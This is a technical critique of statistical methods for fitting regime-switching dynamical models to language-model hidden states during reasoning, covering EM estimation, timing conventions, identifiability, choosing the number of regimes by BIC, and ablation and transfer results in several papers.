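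For example, take rules A (x' = 0.9x) and B (x' = 0.5x + 2) from the first section, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The state moves from 2 to 3.1, and the prior probability of B is 0.1. Rule A predicts 1.8 and misses by 1.3, while B predicts 3 and misses by 0.1. Leaving out a constant that cancels, the densities are exp(−1.3²/0.5) = 0.034 and exp(−0.1²/0.5) = 0.980. The posterior probability of B is then

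0.1 × 0.980 / (0.1 × 0.980 + 0.9 × 0.034) ≈ 0.76

so a single move is enough to overturn a prior of nine to one.

The backward pass starts at the end of the trace and collects the evidence from later states:

β_T(k) = 1, and β_t(i) = Σ_j Π_ij f_{t+1}(j) β_{t+1}(j) / c_{t+1}

Multiplying the two passes gives the probability of each regime, and of each pair of successive regimes, given the whole trace:

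γ_t(k) = a_t(k) β_t(k)

ξ_t(i, j) = a_t(i) Π_ij f_{t+1}(j) β_{t+1}(j) / c_{t+1}

These probabilities become the weights for new estimates. Let z_t be x_t with a 1 appended, and let e_t be the error x_t − A_k x_{t−1} − b_k. Sums run over all steps of all traces.

[A_k, b_k] = (Σ γ_t(k) x_t z_{t−1}ᵀ) (Σ γ_t(k) z_{t−1} z_{t−1}ᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Q_k = Σ γ_t(k) e_t e_tᵀ / Σ γ_t(k) + λI

Π_ij = (Σ ξ_t(i, j) + κ) / Σ_m (Σ ξ_t(i, m) + κ)

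The first line is weighted least squares. If the move from 2 to 3.1 in the example were the last in its trace, it would count as about three quarters of an observation for rule B and one quarter for rule A. The new π_k is the average of γ_2(k) over traces. Harrasse and colleagues set λ to 0.0001, which keeps the matrices invertible, and κ to 1. Carson and Reisizadeh's formulas include neither λ nor κ.

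Without λ and κ, no round can lower the likelihood, so a clear fall points to a programming error. Carson and Reisizadeh mention stopping when the parameters or the log-likelihood barely change, or after a maximum number of rounds. Harrasse and colleagues run 50 rounds. A fixed number of rounds is acceptable if the log-likelihood has levelled off by then, which is easy to check with a plot.

### Which regime drives which move

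The two timing conventions in Carson and Reisizadeh's paper are interchangeable until an analyst fits the model under one and predicts under the other.

Carson and Reisizadeh's prediction formula weights the rules by the probability of each regime at t, given the states up to t. In the main text, the regime at t produces the next state, so the weights are correct. In the appendix, it produces x_t, so the analyst must apply the transition table to the weights before predicting the next state. If both rules in the example have a persistence of 0.9, the weight for rule B falls from 0.76 to 0.71, and the predicted next state is 3.33 instead of 3.37. The gap would be larger for regimes that last only a step or two. They also write that forward-backward inference supplies these probabilities, but a backward pass would use the state being predicted and so inflate the score.

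Harrasse and colleagues' printed formulas mix the conventions within one round. Their forward and backward passes assign the move from t to t+1 to the regime at t+1, but their regression weights this move by γ_t, the probability of the regime behind the previous move. In the noiseless record from the first section, the state goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 3.5 under rule B, then to 3.15 and 2.835 under rule A. With the correct weights, the regression recovers B exactly. With weights one step late, it omits the move from 0 to 2, includes the move from 3.5 to 3.15, and returns x' = 0.16x + 2.77, which lowers the fixed point of B from 4 to about 3.3.

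This error would put one move under the wrong rule at every switch, so it would do the most harm where regimes are short. Harrasse and colleagues report an average persistence of 0.70 for the base Llama 8B and 0.82 for its reasoning-trained counterpart. At these values, about 30% of the regression weight in the base model and 18% in the reasoning-trained model would fall on moves from a different regime, which could affect the comparison between them. The error may only be a slip in the write-up, which anyone can check against their released code. Carson and Reisizadeh's regression uses γ_{t+1}, which matches their backward pass.

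### Filtered, smoothed and most likely paths

The forward pass gives filtered probabilities, a_t(k), which depend only on the states up to time t. The smoothed probabilities, γ_t(k), also depend on later states, so they can change the label of an earlier move. Suppose the next state in the example, after 3.1, is 2.8, where rule A predicted 2.79 and rule B predicted 3.55. Because this fits A better, the probability that B produced the earlier move to 3.1 drops from 0.76 to 0.57. If the state after that is 2.5, the probability drops to 0.40, and the label for the move to 3.1 changes from B to A.

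To draw segments, the analyst has to turn probabilities into labels. The simplest way is to take the most probable regime at each step. Harrasse and colleagues do this with the smoothed probabilities. The alternative is the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the single most probable sequence of regimes. It replaces the sum in the forward pass with a maximum,

v_t(k) = f_t(k) max_i [v_{t−1}(i) Π_ik], with v_2(k) = π_k f_2(k)

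and records which i gave the maximum, so that the analyst can trace the best path back from the end.

The two methods can disagree even over two moves. If the trace ends at 2.8, there are four possible sequences of rules for the moves to 3.1 and then to 2.8.

| Rules for the two moves | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, A | 41% |
| A, B | 1% |
| B, A | 15% |
| B, B | 43% |

Choosing the more probable label for each move separately gives B for the first (57%) and A for the second (56%), with a boundary between them. But the sequence B, A has a probability of only 15%, and the probability of any switch is only 16%. The Viterbi path is B, B, which has no boundary, but it is only slightly more probable than A, A, so it would be unwise to rely on it either.

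Harrasse and colleagues compute persistence by counting how often neighbouring labels agree, so spurious boundaries like this one would lower their figures. Viterbi paths tend to make the opposite error and miss brief switches. Summing ξ_t(i, j) over all t and all pairs with i ≠ j gives the expected number of switches without assigning labels, and this number seems a better basis for comparing models. For marking segments in a text, smoothed probabilities are more informative than a Viterbi path alone, provided the analyst leaves uncertain sentences unlabelled. In the example, neither move would get a label at a threshold of 0.8.

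A warning issued while the language model is still generating text can only use filtered probabilities. When Harrasse and colleagues intervene during generation, they note that forward-backward probabilities are unavailable and assign the current state to the regime with the nearest centre. They could have used the forward pass alone, which takes account of the last move as well as the position. But because they intervene every 20 tokens, they would first have had to refit their sentence-level rules at that spacing.

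### When the continuous state is hidden too

In the full SLDS, the analyst cannot compute f_t(k), so the forward pass above does not work. The usual alternatives are variational inference and sampling.

Balsells-Rodas, Wang and Li (2023), in *On the Identifiability of Switching Dynamical Systems*, use the variational approach. A neural network reads the whole sequence of measurements y and proposes a distribution q over possible paths x. The procedure draws a path from q and treats it as known, which makes an exact forward pass possible again. It then adjusts the network and the model together to raise a lower bound on the log-likelihood:

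log p(y) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x)] − KL(q(x | y) ‖ p(x))

The first term is high when the proposed paths reproduce the measurements. The second penalizes proposals that depart from the switching dynamics. The bound lies below the true log-likelihood by an amount that depends on how well q can match the correct distribution over paths. The method is therefore not guaranteed in general to find the true parameters, even with unlimited data.

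The two terms can also be poorly balanced. In simulations with three regimes and a two-dimensional hidden state, the method recovered the labels almost perfectly (F1 scores of at least 0.996) from measurements with up to 100 dimensions, and the average error in the fitted rules was at most 0.031. When the measurements were small colour videos of a moving ball, the labels were still good (0.988), but the error in the rules rose to 0.309, so accurate segments don't guarantee accurate rules. Balsells-Rodas and his co-authors attribute the larger error to the reconstruction term outweighing the other term.

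Sampling methods draw the regimes, the hidden path and the parameters in turn, each given the current values of the others. Linderman and colleagues fitted their recurrent version this way. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each boundary is, but sampling takes much more computation.

The open-source Python package SSM, from Scott Linderman's lab, fits the switching autoregression by EM and the full SLDS by variational methods, with or without recurrent switching. The statsmodels package fits Hamilton-type models and returns filtered and smoothed probabilities, but only for one-dimensional series.

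### When the data determine the regimes

A fitting procedure can only recover the regimes if no other set of rules would produce the same data. Statisticians call such a model identifiable, ignoring harmless differences such as how the regimes are numbered. Harrasse and colleagues prove in three steps that the switching autoregression is identifiable. Given x_t, the next state follows a mixture of K Gaussians, and by a 1968 theorem of Yakowitz and Spragins, such a mixture determines its components up to their order. Each component is centred at A_k x_t + b_k, so following the centre as x_t varies gives A_k and b_k. Once the rules are known, the joint distribution of three consecutive states determines the transition table. Traces of only two sentences can therefore help to estimate the rules but contain no information about switching.

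The proof assumes that the data came from a process of exactly this form, that the analyst knows K, that the regimes have different Gaussian predictions at almost every point, that every switch is possible, and that no covariance is singular. By also assuming that the influence of the starting probabilities fades exponentially, Harrasse and colleagues show that the maximum-likelihood estimate approaches the true parameters as the trajectory grows without limit.

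They call correct specification and identifiable regimes "idealized assumptions" and say that their empirical procedure does not impose them. They are right to be cautious, because they choose K from the data, reasoning traces are numerous and short rather than endless, and EM may stop at a fit with a lower likelihood than the maximum-likelihood estimate. The theorem rules out one kind of ambiguity in an ideal case, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular fit.

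Balsells-Rodas and colleagues had already proved a more general result in their 2023 paper, which allows the rules to be smooth nonlinear functions and K to be unknown, as long as it is finite. For the SLDS proper, they show that if the measurements depend on the hidden state through a suitable piecewise linear function, the data determine the hidden state only up to an affine change of coordinates, x → Hx + c. This change turns a linear rule A_k into H A_k H⁻¹, which has different entries but the same eigenvalues, and so the same rates of growth and decay. We can therefore interpret persistence and decay rates, but not individual entries of A_k.

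Everything so far applies to switches that do not depend on x_t. *End-to-End Identifiable and Consistent Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (Balsells-Rodas, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) allows the chance of a switch to depend on the previous continuous state. Among other conditions, its theorem requires a region in which every regime is more likely to continue than to end and, for each regime, a possible history that makes it clearly the most probable. Higher persistence can partly make up for weaker separation between regimes, and vice versa. Suppose K regimes start out equally probable and the minimum persistence is 1 − ε. A single move then makes one regime more probable than all the others together if the move is more than (K − 1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times as probable under that regime as under any other. With four regimes, this threshold is 3.4 at a persistence of 0.9 and 4.7 at 0.7. Longer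 histories can also make up for weaker separation, but a typical trace in Carson and Reisizadeh's main corpus has only four moves.

Their experiments also show that a wrong assumption about switching can harm forecasting much more than segmentation. They simulated videos of a ball in a box, with four regimes for its direction, so that switches happened only at the walls. A version of their model with position-dependent switching labelled the observed frames perfectly, and a version with a plain Markov chain still reached an F1 score of 0.87. When predicting the regimes of later frames, the position-dependent version scored 0.93 and the Markov version 0.36. The switching autoregression may similarly segment finished reasoning traces tolerably well but forecast the next switch poorly.

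### How fits go wrong

EM can converge to a local maximum of the likelihood that is not the global one. Segments that change with the random seed are a sign of this. To address it, one can run the fit from perhaps twenty starting points, keep the fit with the highest likelihood, and compare its labels with those of the runners-up using normalized mutual information (NMI). If fits with nearly equal likelihoods divide the same traces at different sentences, the data do not determine where the boundaries are, and reporting only the best fit would hide this.

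Harrasse and colleagues repeated their fits and found that, for a given model and dataset, the standard deviation between runs reached about 1.2 for the effective number of regimes and 0.10 for persistence, though it was often much smaller. Two fits can have the same persistence but quite different boundaries, so agreement between the labels from different starts is the more important check if the segments are meant to mark phases of reasoning. Neither Harrasse and colleagues nor Carson and Reisizadeh report this agreement.

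Some regimes may end up almost empty. Balsells-Rodas and his co-authors describe this "state collapse" in both papers, and warn in the earlier one that it is common in high-dimensional data and that results depend heavily on tuning. The sum of γ_t(k) over all steps gives the effective number of moves in regime k. The exponential of the entropy of the regimes' shares of these moves gives the effective number of regimes. For example, shares of 70%, 28%, 1% and 1% give 2.0, so the fit effectively uses only two of its four regimes. This check does not detect a surplus regime that copies an existing one, because every regime then has plenty of data.

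A nearly empty regime often has a singular covariance as well. With d = 40, each coordinate of a rule has 41 coefficients, so a regime with 41 moves or fewer can usually fit them all exactly. Its errors are then zero and its likelihood has no upper limit. The covariance of the errors doesn't reach full rank until the regime has 81 moves. The λ that Harrasse and colleagues add keeps the variances above zero but still lets them become very small. If a direction has a typical variance of 1, shrinking it to 0.0001 adds 4.6 to the log-likelihood of every move in the regime, and this gain may lead EM to create a small regime. This probably happens where a language model gets stuck repeating a sentence, since the hidden states then barely change. A smallest eigenvalue of Q_k close to λ is a sign of the problem. Raising λ, sharing one covariance among the regimes, or lowering d would all help.

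Very short trajectories also provide little evidence about switching. Carson and Reisizadeh's main corpus contains only about 30,000 pairs of successive moves from which to estimate it. If the persistence were 0.9, about 73% of four-move traces would contain no switch. A regime could then fit one kind of trace, such as those from a particular dataset or language model, instead of a phase within traces. The analyst can check for this by counting the traces that keep a single label throughout and testing whether the dataset alone predicts the label.

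The last risk is that the prior creates the persistence. Harrasse and colleagues varied κ, which they describe as a prior that encourages persistence, from 0 to 5. The effective number of regimes changed by at most 0.10, two measures of the transition table changed by less than 0.01, and the contrast between base and reasoning-trained models remained. However, the printed formula adds κ to every entry of the transition table, which pulls each row toward equal probabilities and so usually lowers persistence. For a regime with ten outgoing transitions, nine of them to itself, κ = 1 and K = 5 reduce the estimated persistence from 0.90 to 0.67. With a thousand transitions in the same proportion, the estimate is 0.897. Small changes are therefore expected in fits that pool many traces, and those they found are good evidence that κ did not produce the long regimes. A prior that favours persistence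 would add to the diagonal only. Anyone who uses one, perhaps to steady a fit to short traces, should also report the persistence estimated without it.

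## Choosing the number of regimes

Expectation-maximization needs the number of regimes K before it can start, and the likelihood alone cannot supply it. A model with five regimes can imitate one with four, so its best fit to the same data is at least as good. Analysts therefore add a penalty for parameters. With p parameters, N observed moves and a log-likelihood ℓ at the best fit, the Bayesian and Akaike information criteria are

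BIC = −2ℓ + p log N

AIC = −2ℓ + 2p

and the analyst picks the K with the lowest score. BIC is the stricter of the two once there are more than seven observations.

Harrasse and colleagues computed BIC for the switching model itself. Carson and Reisizadeh chose K = 4 for their main corpus using a simpler model without switching over time. Abbas uses three named modes, a number that seems to come from a view of reasoning rather than a search over K. Gupta and Kumar did not recover the phases under any of the hyperparameter settings they tried, so one unlucky setting is less likely to explain their negative result.

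### Clusters in the errors of a single rule

Carson and Reisizadeh fitted one linear rule to all the transitions, projected its errors onto their 40 directions, and fitted mixtures of Gaussians to the projected errors. They write that BIC and AIC suggest four components, but don't give the scores. They also call four regimes a parsimonious choice that keeps the computation tractable, and concede that the true structure is more complex.

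The AIC and BIC scores would have been informative. At d = 40, each Gaussian has 861 parameters (40 for its mean, 820 for its covariance and one for its weight). With 40,000 transitions, another component lowers BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than about 4,560, or 0.114 per transition. For AIC, the threshold is 861, or 0.022 per transition. If both criteria had their minimum at four, the fourth component added more than 0.114 per transition and the fifth less than 0.022, and such a sharp drop would be good evidence for four clusters.

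A cluster of prediction errors from a single linear rule need not correspond to a regime. Take rules A (x' = 0.9x) and B (x' = 0.5x + 2), and suppose half the states lie near 0 and half near 10, with both rules equally common in each place. The best single rule is then x' = 0.7x + 1. From 0, A gives a value 1 below the prediction and B gives a value 1 above it. From 10, the signs of these errors are reversed. The errors therefore form two clusters, but each contains as many moves under A as under B.

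Shuffling all 40,000 moves would also give the same clusters and the same K, even though no persistence would be left.

The errors of a linear fit can form clusters even when the dynamics never switch. Suppose the states lie near 0, 5 and 10, and the next state x' always follows the smooth rule x' = x²/10. The best straight line is x' = x − 0.83, which leaves errors of about +0.83 at both ends and −1.67 in the middle, so a mixture model fitted to the errors would find two clusters.

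Uneven noise has a similar effect, which becomes much stronger in high dimensions. Suppose one rule governs every move, but the errors are 1.5 times as large in every direction for half of the sentences, perhaps the longer ones. The errors then have heavier tails than a Gaussian. In 40 dimensions, a mixture of a narrow and a wide component would improve the log-likelihood by about 0.9 per transition, which is eight times what BIC requires. Carson and Reisizadeh found that neither a Gaussian nor a Laplace distribution fits the lengths of their errors, and took this as a reason to introduce regimes. But uneven noise around a single rule would probably produce the same misfit, and so would pooling eight language models.

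Carson and Reisizadeh give two different reasons for using K = 3 regimes for the dialogues with misleading prompts. In the main text, they base the choice on a belief score, which measures how strongly the language model affirms the false claim when asked about it directly. The scores clustered near 0 and 1, which suggested one regime for scores below 0.2, one for scores above 0.8, and one for the transition. In the appendix, they write that they chose three by BIC on validation data.

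Using BIC on validation data penalises complexity twice, because a model that overfits already predicts new data poorly. If a tenth of the roughly 147,000 transitions in the dialogues were used for validation, a fourth regime would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 0.80 per validation transition to be selected, even though any reliable gain should have counted in its favour. Three regimes may therefore be too few, but it is hard to say without the scores for other values of K.

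### The penalty for another regime

In the switching model, each regime at d = 40 has 1,600 parameters in A_k, 40 in b_k and 820 in Q_k, or 2,460 in all. The transition table has another K(K − 1). Going from four regimes to five therefore adds 2,468 parameters. With 40,000 transitions, log N is about 10.6, so BIC falls only if the log-likelihood rises by more than

½ × 2,468 × 10.6 ≈ 13,100

or 0.33 per transition. The fifth regime has to make a typical observed move about 1.4 times as probable.

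This threshold is nearly three times the threshold for adding a component to the mixture of Gaussians, so the same data could support four clusters of errors but only two or three regimes. The data could also support more than four regimes, because a switching model can use differences in slope and the order of the moves. The K from one model is therefore a poor guide to the K for the other.

Reducing the error variance by only 1.6% in each of the 40 dimensions would raise the log-likelihood by the required 0.33 per transition. The required gain is much larger when there are fewer data. If Carson and Reisizadeh's transitions were spread evenly over their eight models and eight datasets, a separate fit for each combination would have 625 transitions. Even a second regime would then have to raise the log-likelihood by 12.7 per transition, which is equivalent to cutting the error variance by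 almost half in every dimension. BIC would probably select a single regime in most of these fits, so the case for four regimes depends on pooling the data.

The threshold also depends on d. At d = 10, a fifth regime adds only 173 parameters, so with 40,000 transitions it needs a gain of 0.023 per transition. We therefore cannot compare Carson and Reisizadeh's K with that of Harrasse and colleagues, because we don't know which d the latter used.

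In their appendix, Harrasse and colleagues describe choosing K separately for each trajectory. This is hardly possible, because at d = 10 a trace of 30 sentences provides 290 numbers to predict, and a model with only two regimes already has 332 parameters. Other captions in the paper refer to one K for each run, meaning one fit to all the traces of a given model, dataset and layer, which makes more sense.

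### Which number the tables report

The effective number of regimes equals K only if every regime has an equal share of the steps, and is lower otherwise. However, the values in Harrasse and colleagues' main results look like averages of whole numbers. One entry is 4.40 with a standard deviation of 0.49, which would result from three runs with four regimes and two with five. Several others are exactly 2.00 or 3.00 with no variation between runs, which would require equal shares in every run.

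The entries are therefore probably the values of K that BIC selected, or counts of the regimes in use. If so, a regime that covers 1% of the steps counts as much as one that covers half. On this reading, BIC selected between 2 and 7.4 regimes on average, depending on the model and dataset.

### Why K grows with the data

If the data come from a switching model with four regimes, a fifth can only fit noise. The log-likelihood it adds hardly grows with N, while the BIC penalty grows with log N, so with enough data BIC should select four. If the switching model is only an approximation, each further regime improves it slightly. The resulting gain in log-likelihood grows in proportion to N, so with enough data it will exceed the penalty, however small the improvement, and BIC will favor adding another regime.

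In an invented example with d = 40, a second regime adds 1.6 per transition to the log-likelihood, and each further regime adds half as much as the one before. The number of regimes chosen then depends strongly on the sample size.

| Transitions | Gain needed per transition | K chosen by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 40,000 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 400,000 | 0.040 | 7 |
| 4,000,000 | 0.0047 | 10 |

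The process is the same in every row, and it has no true number of regimes.

Harrasse and colleagues found that predictive gains taper after the first few regimes and interpret this as support for a switching process with few states. But the gains in the example taper too. Approximating a smooth curve with more and more straight pieces also gives diminishing returns, so tapering does not distinguish a switching process from a smooth one.

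Sample size also matters when K is used as evidence that models differ, because a model that writes longer solutions supplies more transitions from the same problems. But sample size can't explain all of these results. SVAMP has about a ninth as many problems as GSM8K, and its problems are shorter, yet the reasoning-trained Qwen 14B averages 7.4 regimes on SVAMP and 6.6 on GSM8K.

The analyst can test whether the selected number of regimes, K, depends on sample size by fitting the model to an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the questions. If K levels off, a fixed number of regimes becomes more plausible. If K is still rising at the full sample, it mainly reflects how finely the data allow the analyst to divide the space.

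### Surplus regimes and the claimed drop in persistence

Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model with too many regimes can generate data with exactly the same distribution as the true model but have lower persistence. They replace one regime with several copies that have the same rule and the same noise. The copies split the probability of entering the original regime in fixed proportions, and each copy leaves for other regimes with the original probabilities. The original probability of staying goes to transitions among the copies. Because every copy moves the state in the same way, the distribution of trajectories doesn't change, but a move from one copy to another now counts as a change of regime.

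Let the original regime cover a share π of the steps and have persistence P. Let δ be the average probability that a trace staying within the regime also stays in the same copy. The overall persistence then falls by

π P (1 − δ)

For example, suppose regimes A and B are equally common and both have a persistence of 0.8. Splitting B into two copies that mix evenly gives this transition table:

| From | To A | To B1 | To B2 |
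|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

A still has a persistence of 0.8, but each copy of B has only 0.4, so the overall persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.6. This drop matches the formula, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The effective number of regimes rises from 2 to 2.8. Both measures can therefore change without any change in the dynamics.

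But the fall may not show up in the labels. In the example, B1 and B2 have equal smoothed probabilities at every step, so a program that breaks ties in a fixed way always picks the same copy. A persistence counted from the labels, as in Harrasse and colleagues' definition, would then stay near 0.8. In practice, exact ties will not occur, and the labels are more likely to switch between the two regimes when the surplus one is a near-copy that has fitted some of the noise.

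The theorem shows that solutions with lower persistence exist, but not that EM finds them or that the drop in persistence is large. If the split regime covers a tenth of the steps and its copies rarely swap, with δ = 0.9, persistence falls by only 0.008. The theorem is therefore not enough to support Harrasse and colleagues' inference that persistence should be stable up to the true number of regimes and drop sharply just above it, so a plot of persistence against K may not reveal the true number.

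There is also no reason to expect persistence to be stable when K is below the true number of regimes. The identifiability result that Harrasse and colleagues appeal to assumes the correct K. With too small a K, the fit has to merge some of the true regimes, and moves between merged regimes no longer count as switches. Suppose there are four regimes, each with a persistence of 0.7 and a 0.1 chance of moving to each of the others. Merging them into two pairs raises the persistence to 0.8, and merging them all into one raises it to 1. One would therefore expect persistence to decline as K increases, well before K reaches the true number.

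The paper contains little direct evidence for the drop in persistence. Harrasse and colleagues mention a "sharp empirical cliff", but the caption of the figure they cite describes BIC curves, and no caption describes a plot of persistence against K.

Two of their tables allow a rough check. One gives persistence for fits that seem to use the K selected by BIC, and the other gives it for fits with K fixed at 5. Together they cover 24 combinations of model and dataset. Persistence was higher at K = 5 in all eight combinations where the average selected K was above 5, and lower in 14 of the other 16. For example, the base Qwen 1.5B on MATH had a persistence of 0.88 with two regimes and 0.59 with five, while the reasoning-trained Qwen 14B on SVAMP had 0.75 with an average of 7.4 regimes and 0.84 with five.

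The two tables may use different layers, and they average over different runs, so individual differences between them deserve limited weight. Overall, though, persistence falls as K rises. Reducing K below the selected number raised persistence every time, which contradicts the idea that persistence is stable in that range. Any persistence figure should therefore be reported with the K used.

BIC can tell the copied model from the true one because it penalises extra parameters, although Harrasse and colleagues also write that no criterion based on the likelihood can. Their claim holds for the likelihood itself. At d = 40 with 40,000 transitions, an exact copy adds about 26,000 to BIC and nothing to the likelihood, so BIC would firmly reject it. A near-copy that fits some curvature or uneven noise is a more realistic danger, because BIC will favour keeping it if it raises the log-likelihood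 by more than 0.33 per transition.

### Other ways to choose

Held-out likelihood measures the benefit of another regime more directly. The analyst fits each K to the traces of some questions, runs the forward pass on the traces of others, and adds up log c_t. This doesn't require counting parameters, and adding an exact copy of an existing regime doesn't raise the total. Because the moves within a trace are not independent, the analyst should compare K values question by question and compute the standard error over questions. A common rule is to take the smallest K within one standard error of the best. Like BIC, held-out likelihood tends to select more regimes as the training data grow if the model is only an approximation. Carson and Reisizadeh report a held-out negative log-likelihood of 155 for one regime and 78 for four, but no other K, so two regimes might have been enough, or eight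 might have been better.

A sticky nonparametric prior removes the need to fix K. It allows an unlimited number of regimes but makes each new one less probable in advance, and it adds weight to the diagonal of the transition table. Neither Carson and Reisizadeh nor Harrasse and colleagues used one. Its main advantage is that it makes frequent switching between two copies of the same regime improbable, so the fit tends to merge them. The likelihood is the same whether the copies are separate or merged, so the preference for long regimes comes entirely from the prior. The prior also doesn't correct for curvature, which can still produce more regimes as the sample grows.

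Agreement between fits from different seeds can also help in choosing K. If K is too large, each run may split a different regime, and if K is too small, each may merge a different pair, so the labels disagree between runs. Agreement alone isn't enough to choose K, though, because a crude division of trajectories into early and late parts would also be consistent across seeds.

Even K may not always be reproducible. For the base Llama 8B on MMLU-Pro, Harrasse and colleagues report an average of 5.20 regimes with a standard deviation of 1.17. If this comes from five runs with whole-number counts, the counts must be either 4, 4, 5, 6, 7 or 3, 5, 6, 6, 6. In both cases, the number of regimes for the same model and dataset would vary by up to three depending on the random seed.

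Simulations can test whether the selection procedure is reliable. The analyst generates traces from a fitted model with, say, four regimes, matching the real data in number and length, and repeats the entire selection. If it often returns three or six, a result of four on the real data means little. An equally important test uses traces simulated from a process without regimes, such as smooth nonlinear dynamics with uneven noise. If the procedure also finds four regimes there, finding four in the hidden states is not evidence of switching.

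### A recommended order of checks

The cheapest checks should come first, since some of them may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. Fit each language model and dataset separately, without removing small movements. If there are too few transitions for this at the chosen d, lower d before pooling anything.
2. Fit K from 1 to about 8, with several starting points each, and plot both BIC and the held-out likelihood. Include a one-regime model with heavy-tailed noise and a smooth nonlinear one. If either predicts as well as the switching models, there is little reason to continue.
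3. Take the smallest K that the held-out likelihood supports and look for surplus regimes. Two regimes whose rules and noise nearly coincide over the observed states should count as one, and persistence should be recomputed after merging them. In the example above, this restores the value of 0.8.
4. Compare the labels from different starting points. If they disagree, try a smaller K.
5. Repeat the selection on smaller samples of questions to see whether K has levelled off.
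6. Run the whole procedure on simulated data with a known number of regimes and on simulated data with none.

The sixth check takes the most computation but is the hardest to replace, because neither BIC nor held-out likelihood has a known error rate on short traces when the model only approximates the process that generated them. The analyst should also report the main results with one fewer and one more regime than the selected K. A finding that holds only at the selected K probably depends on where that fit placed the regime boundaries.

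## Testing whether switching improves prediction

A stable fit with a sensible K is still of little use if a simpler model predicts the next state equally well. The usual score is the one-step R²,

R² = 1 − Σ ‖x_{t+1} − x̂_{t+1}‖² / Σ ‖x_{t+1} − x̄‖²

where x̂_{t+1} is the forecast and x̄ is the average state. A perfect forecast scores 1, always guessing the average scores 0, and a forecast worse than the average scores below 0.

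### The ablation results

Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted one linear rule to the hidden states by ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large coefficients), which gave an R² of 0.51. For the switching model with four regimes and 40 dimensions, they report an R² of 0.68 on held-out trajectories in the main text and 0.74 in the ablation table, which compares the model with versions that lack one component.

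| Model | R² | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Four regimes, 40 dimensions | 0.74 | 78 |
| One regime, 40 dimensions | 0.58 | 155 |
| Four regimes, no projection | 0.60 | 210 |
| Four regimes, no dependence on the present state | 0.35 | 290 |
| One linear rule (ridge regression) | 0.51 | 180 |

The top two rows isolate the effect of switching. Going from one regime to four lowers the unexplained share of the variance from 0.42 to 0.26, a 38% reduction, which would be a large improvement. However, the table has no standard errors, and the paper doesn't explain why the same model scores 0.68 in one place and 0.74 in another, a difference more than a third as large as the gain from switching.

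They attribute the low score without projection to overfitting or noise, which is plausible. Without projection, even for their narrowest language model, each regime has 2,049 coefficients per coordinate and only about 10,000 transitions to estimate them from. The result suggests that 40 dimensions suit a sample of this size.

### Full state or reduced state

Carson and Reisizadeh print a formula for forecasting the full hidden state. It adjusts the present state along the 40 retained directions and predicts no change along the others. But when they describe their transfer tests, they cite the same formula for forecasts of the projected state, and they don't specify which state the ablation scores refer to.

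If the retained and discarded directions each hold half of the variance, the two kinds of score are related by

R²(full) = ½ R²(retained) + ½ R²(discarded)

Suppose 0.68 and 0.74 are the same model's scores on the full state and on the retained directions. Predicting no change must then score 0.62 on the discarded directions. The one-regime version, which scores 0.58 on the retained directions, would score 0.60 on the full state. Switching would therefore add only 0.08, about half the 0.17 difference between 0.51 and 0.68. This is only one possible reading, and publishing both scores for every model would show whether it is correct.

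Carson and Reisizadeh do not report the score of the no-change forecast, x̂_{t+1} = x_t, or explain why they left it out. This forecast is an important baseline for any slowly changing series. If a coordinate has constant variance and its successive values have correlation r, the no-change forecast has an R² of 2r − 1, and the best linear forecast from the current value has an R² of r². At r = 0.9 these are 0.80 and 0.81, so a high R² would require almost no model. At r = 0.5 they are 0 and 0.25.

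The ablation table indirectly bounds the score of the no-change forecast. Without dependence on the present state, the fitted rule is "stay where you are, plus a constant push for the current regime", and it scores 0.35. Setting the pushes to zero gives the no-change forecast, so if the pushes help at all, that forecast must score below 0.35 and cannot by itself account for the 0.74. But this is hard to reconcile with the no-change score of 0.62 on the discarded directions. One would expect the leading directions to change more slowly than the rest, because they carry lasting features such as the topic, and so to have a higher no-change score.

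### Transfer between tasks and models

Carson and Reisizadeh also fitted the switching model to one language model's traces on one task and applied it elsewhere.

| Fitted to | Same model and task | Same model, other tasks | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B on GSM8K | 0.73 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.28–0.48 |
| Mistral-7B on StrategyQA | 0.71 | 0.60–0.63 | 0.30–0.42 |
| Gemma-7B on BoolQ | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.29–0.55 |
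| DeepSeek-67B on CommonsenseQA | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.36–0.45 |

The 0.55 is for Gemma-2B, a smaller model from the same family. All the other transfers between models score 0.48 or less.

The fall from 0.73 to 0.65 when the rules fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K are applied to StrategyQA may have little to do with the tasks. According to the paper's appendix, the fitting and the evaluation both used all available trajectories, so the scores for the same model and task appear to be in-sample. With 41 coefficients per coordinate in each of four regimes and about 1,350 transitions, overfitting alone would produce a fall of this size. If the corpus were spread evenly over models and tasks, there would be less than half that many transitions. The scores on other tasks are more informative because the fit did not use those traces.

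The scores on other models are hard to interpret because hidden states differ in length between models. The scores could also arise without shared dynamics. For example, a rule that multiplies every coordinate by 0.6 would score 0.36 on any language model whose successive states have a correlation of 0.6. Carson and Reisizadeh write that the switching model often beats a single linear rule when transferred to other models, but they do not show the comparison.

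Harrasse and colleagues fitted rules to base models and their reasoning-trained counterparts, at middle layers on GSM8K and SVAMP, then applied each model's rules to the other's traces. On the traces they were fitted to, the rules had an R² of 0.45 to 0.65 for base models and 0.24 to 0.48 for reasoning-trained ones. Base-model rules lost 25.1% of the R² on average when applied to reasoning traces, compared with 17.4% in the other direction. Harrasse and colleagues interpret the asymmetry as a sign that reasoning training adds organisation that the base rules miss.

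The asymmetry in the percentages comes from their denominator, the score of the target's own rules, which is always lower for the reasoning-trained model. The average absolute losses are nearly equal, at 0.097 and 0.096, and in three of the six settings the larger absolute loss is in the opposite direction.

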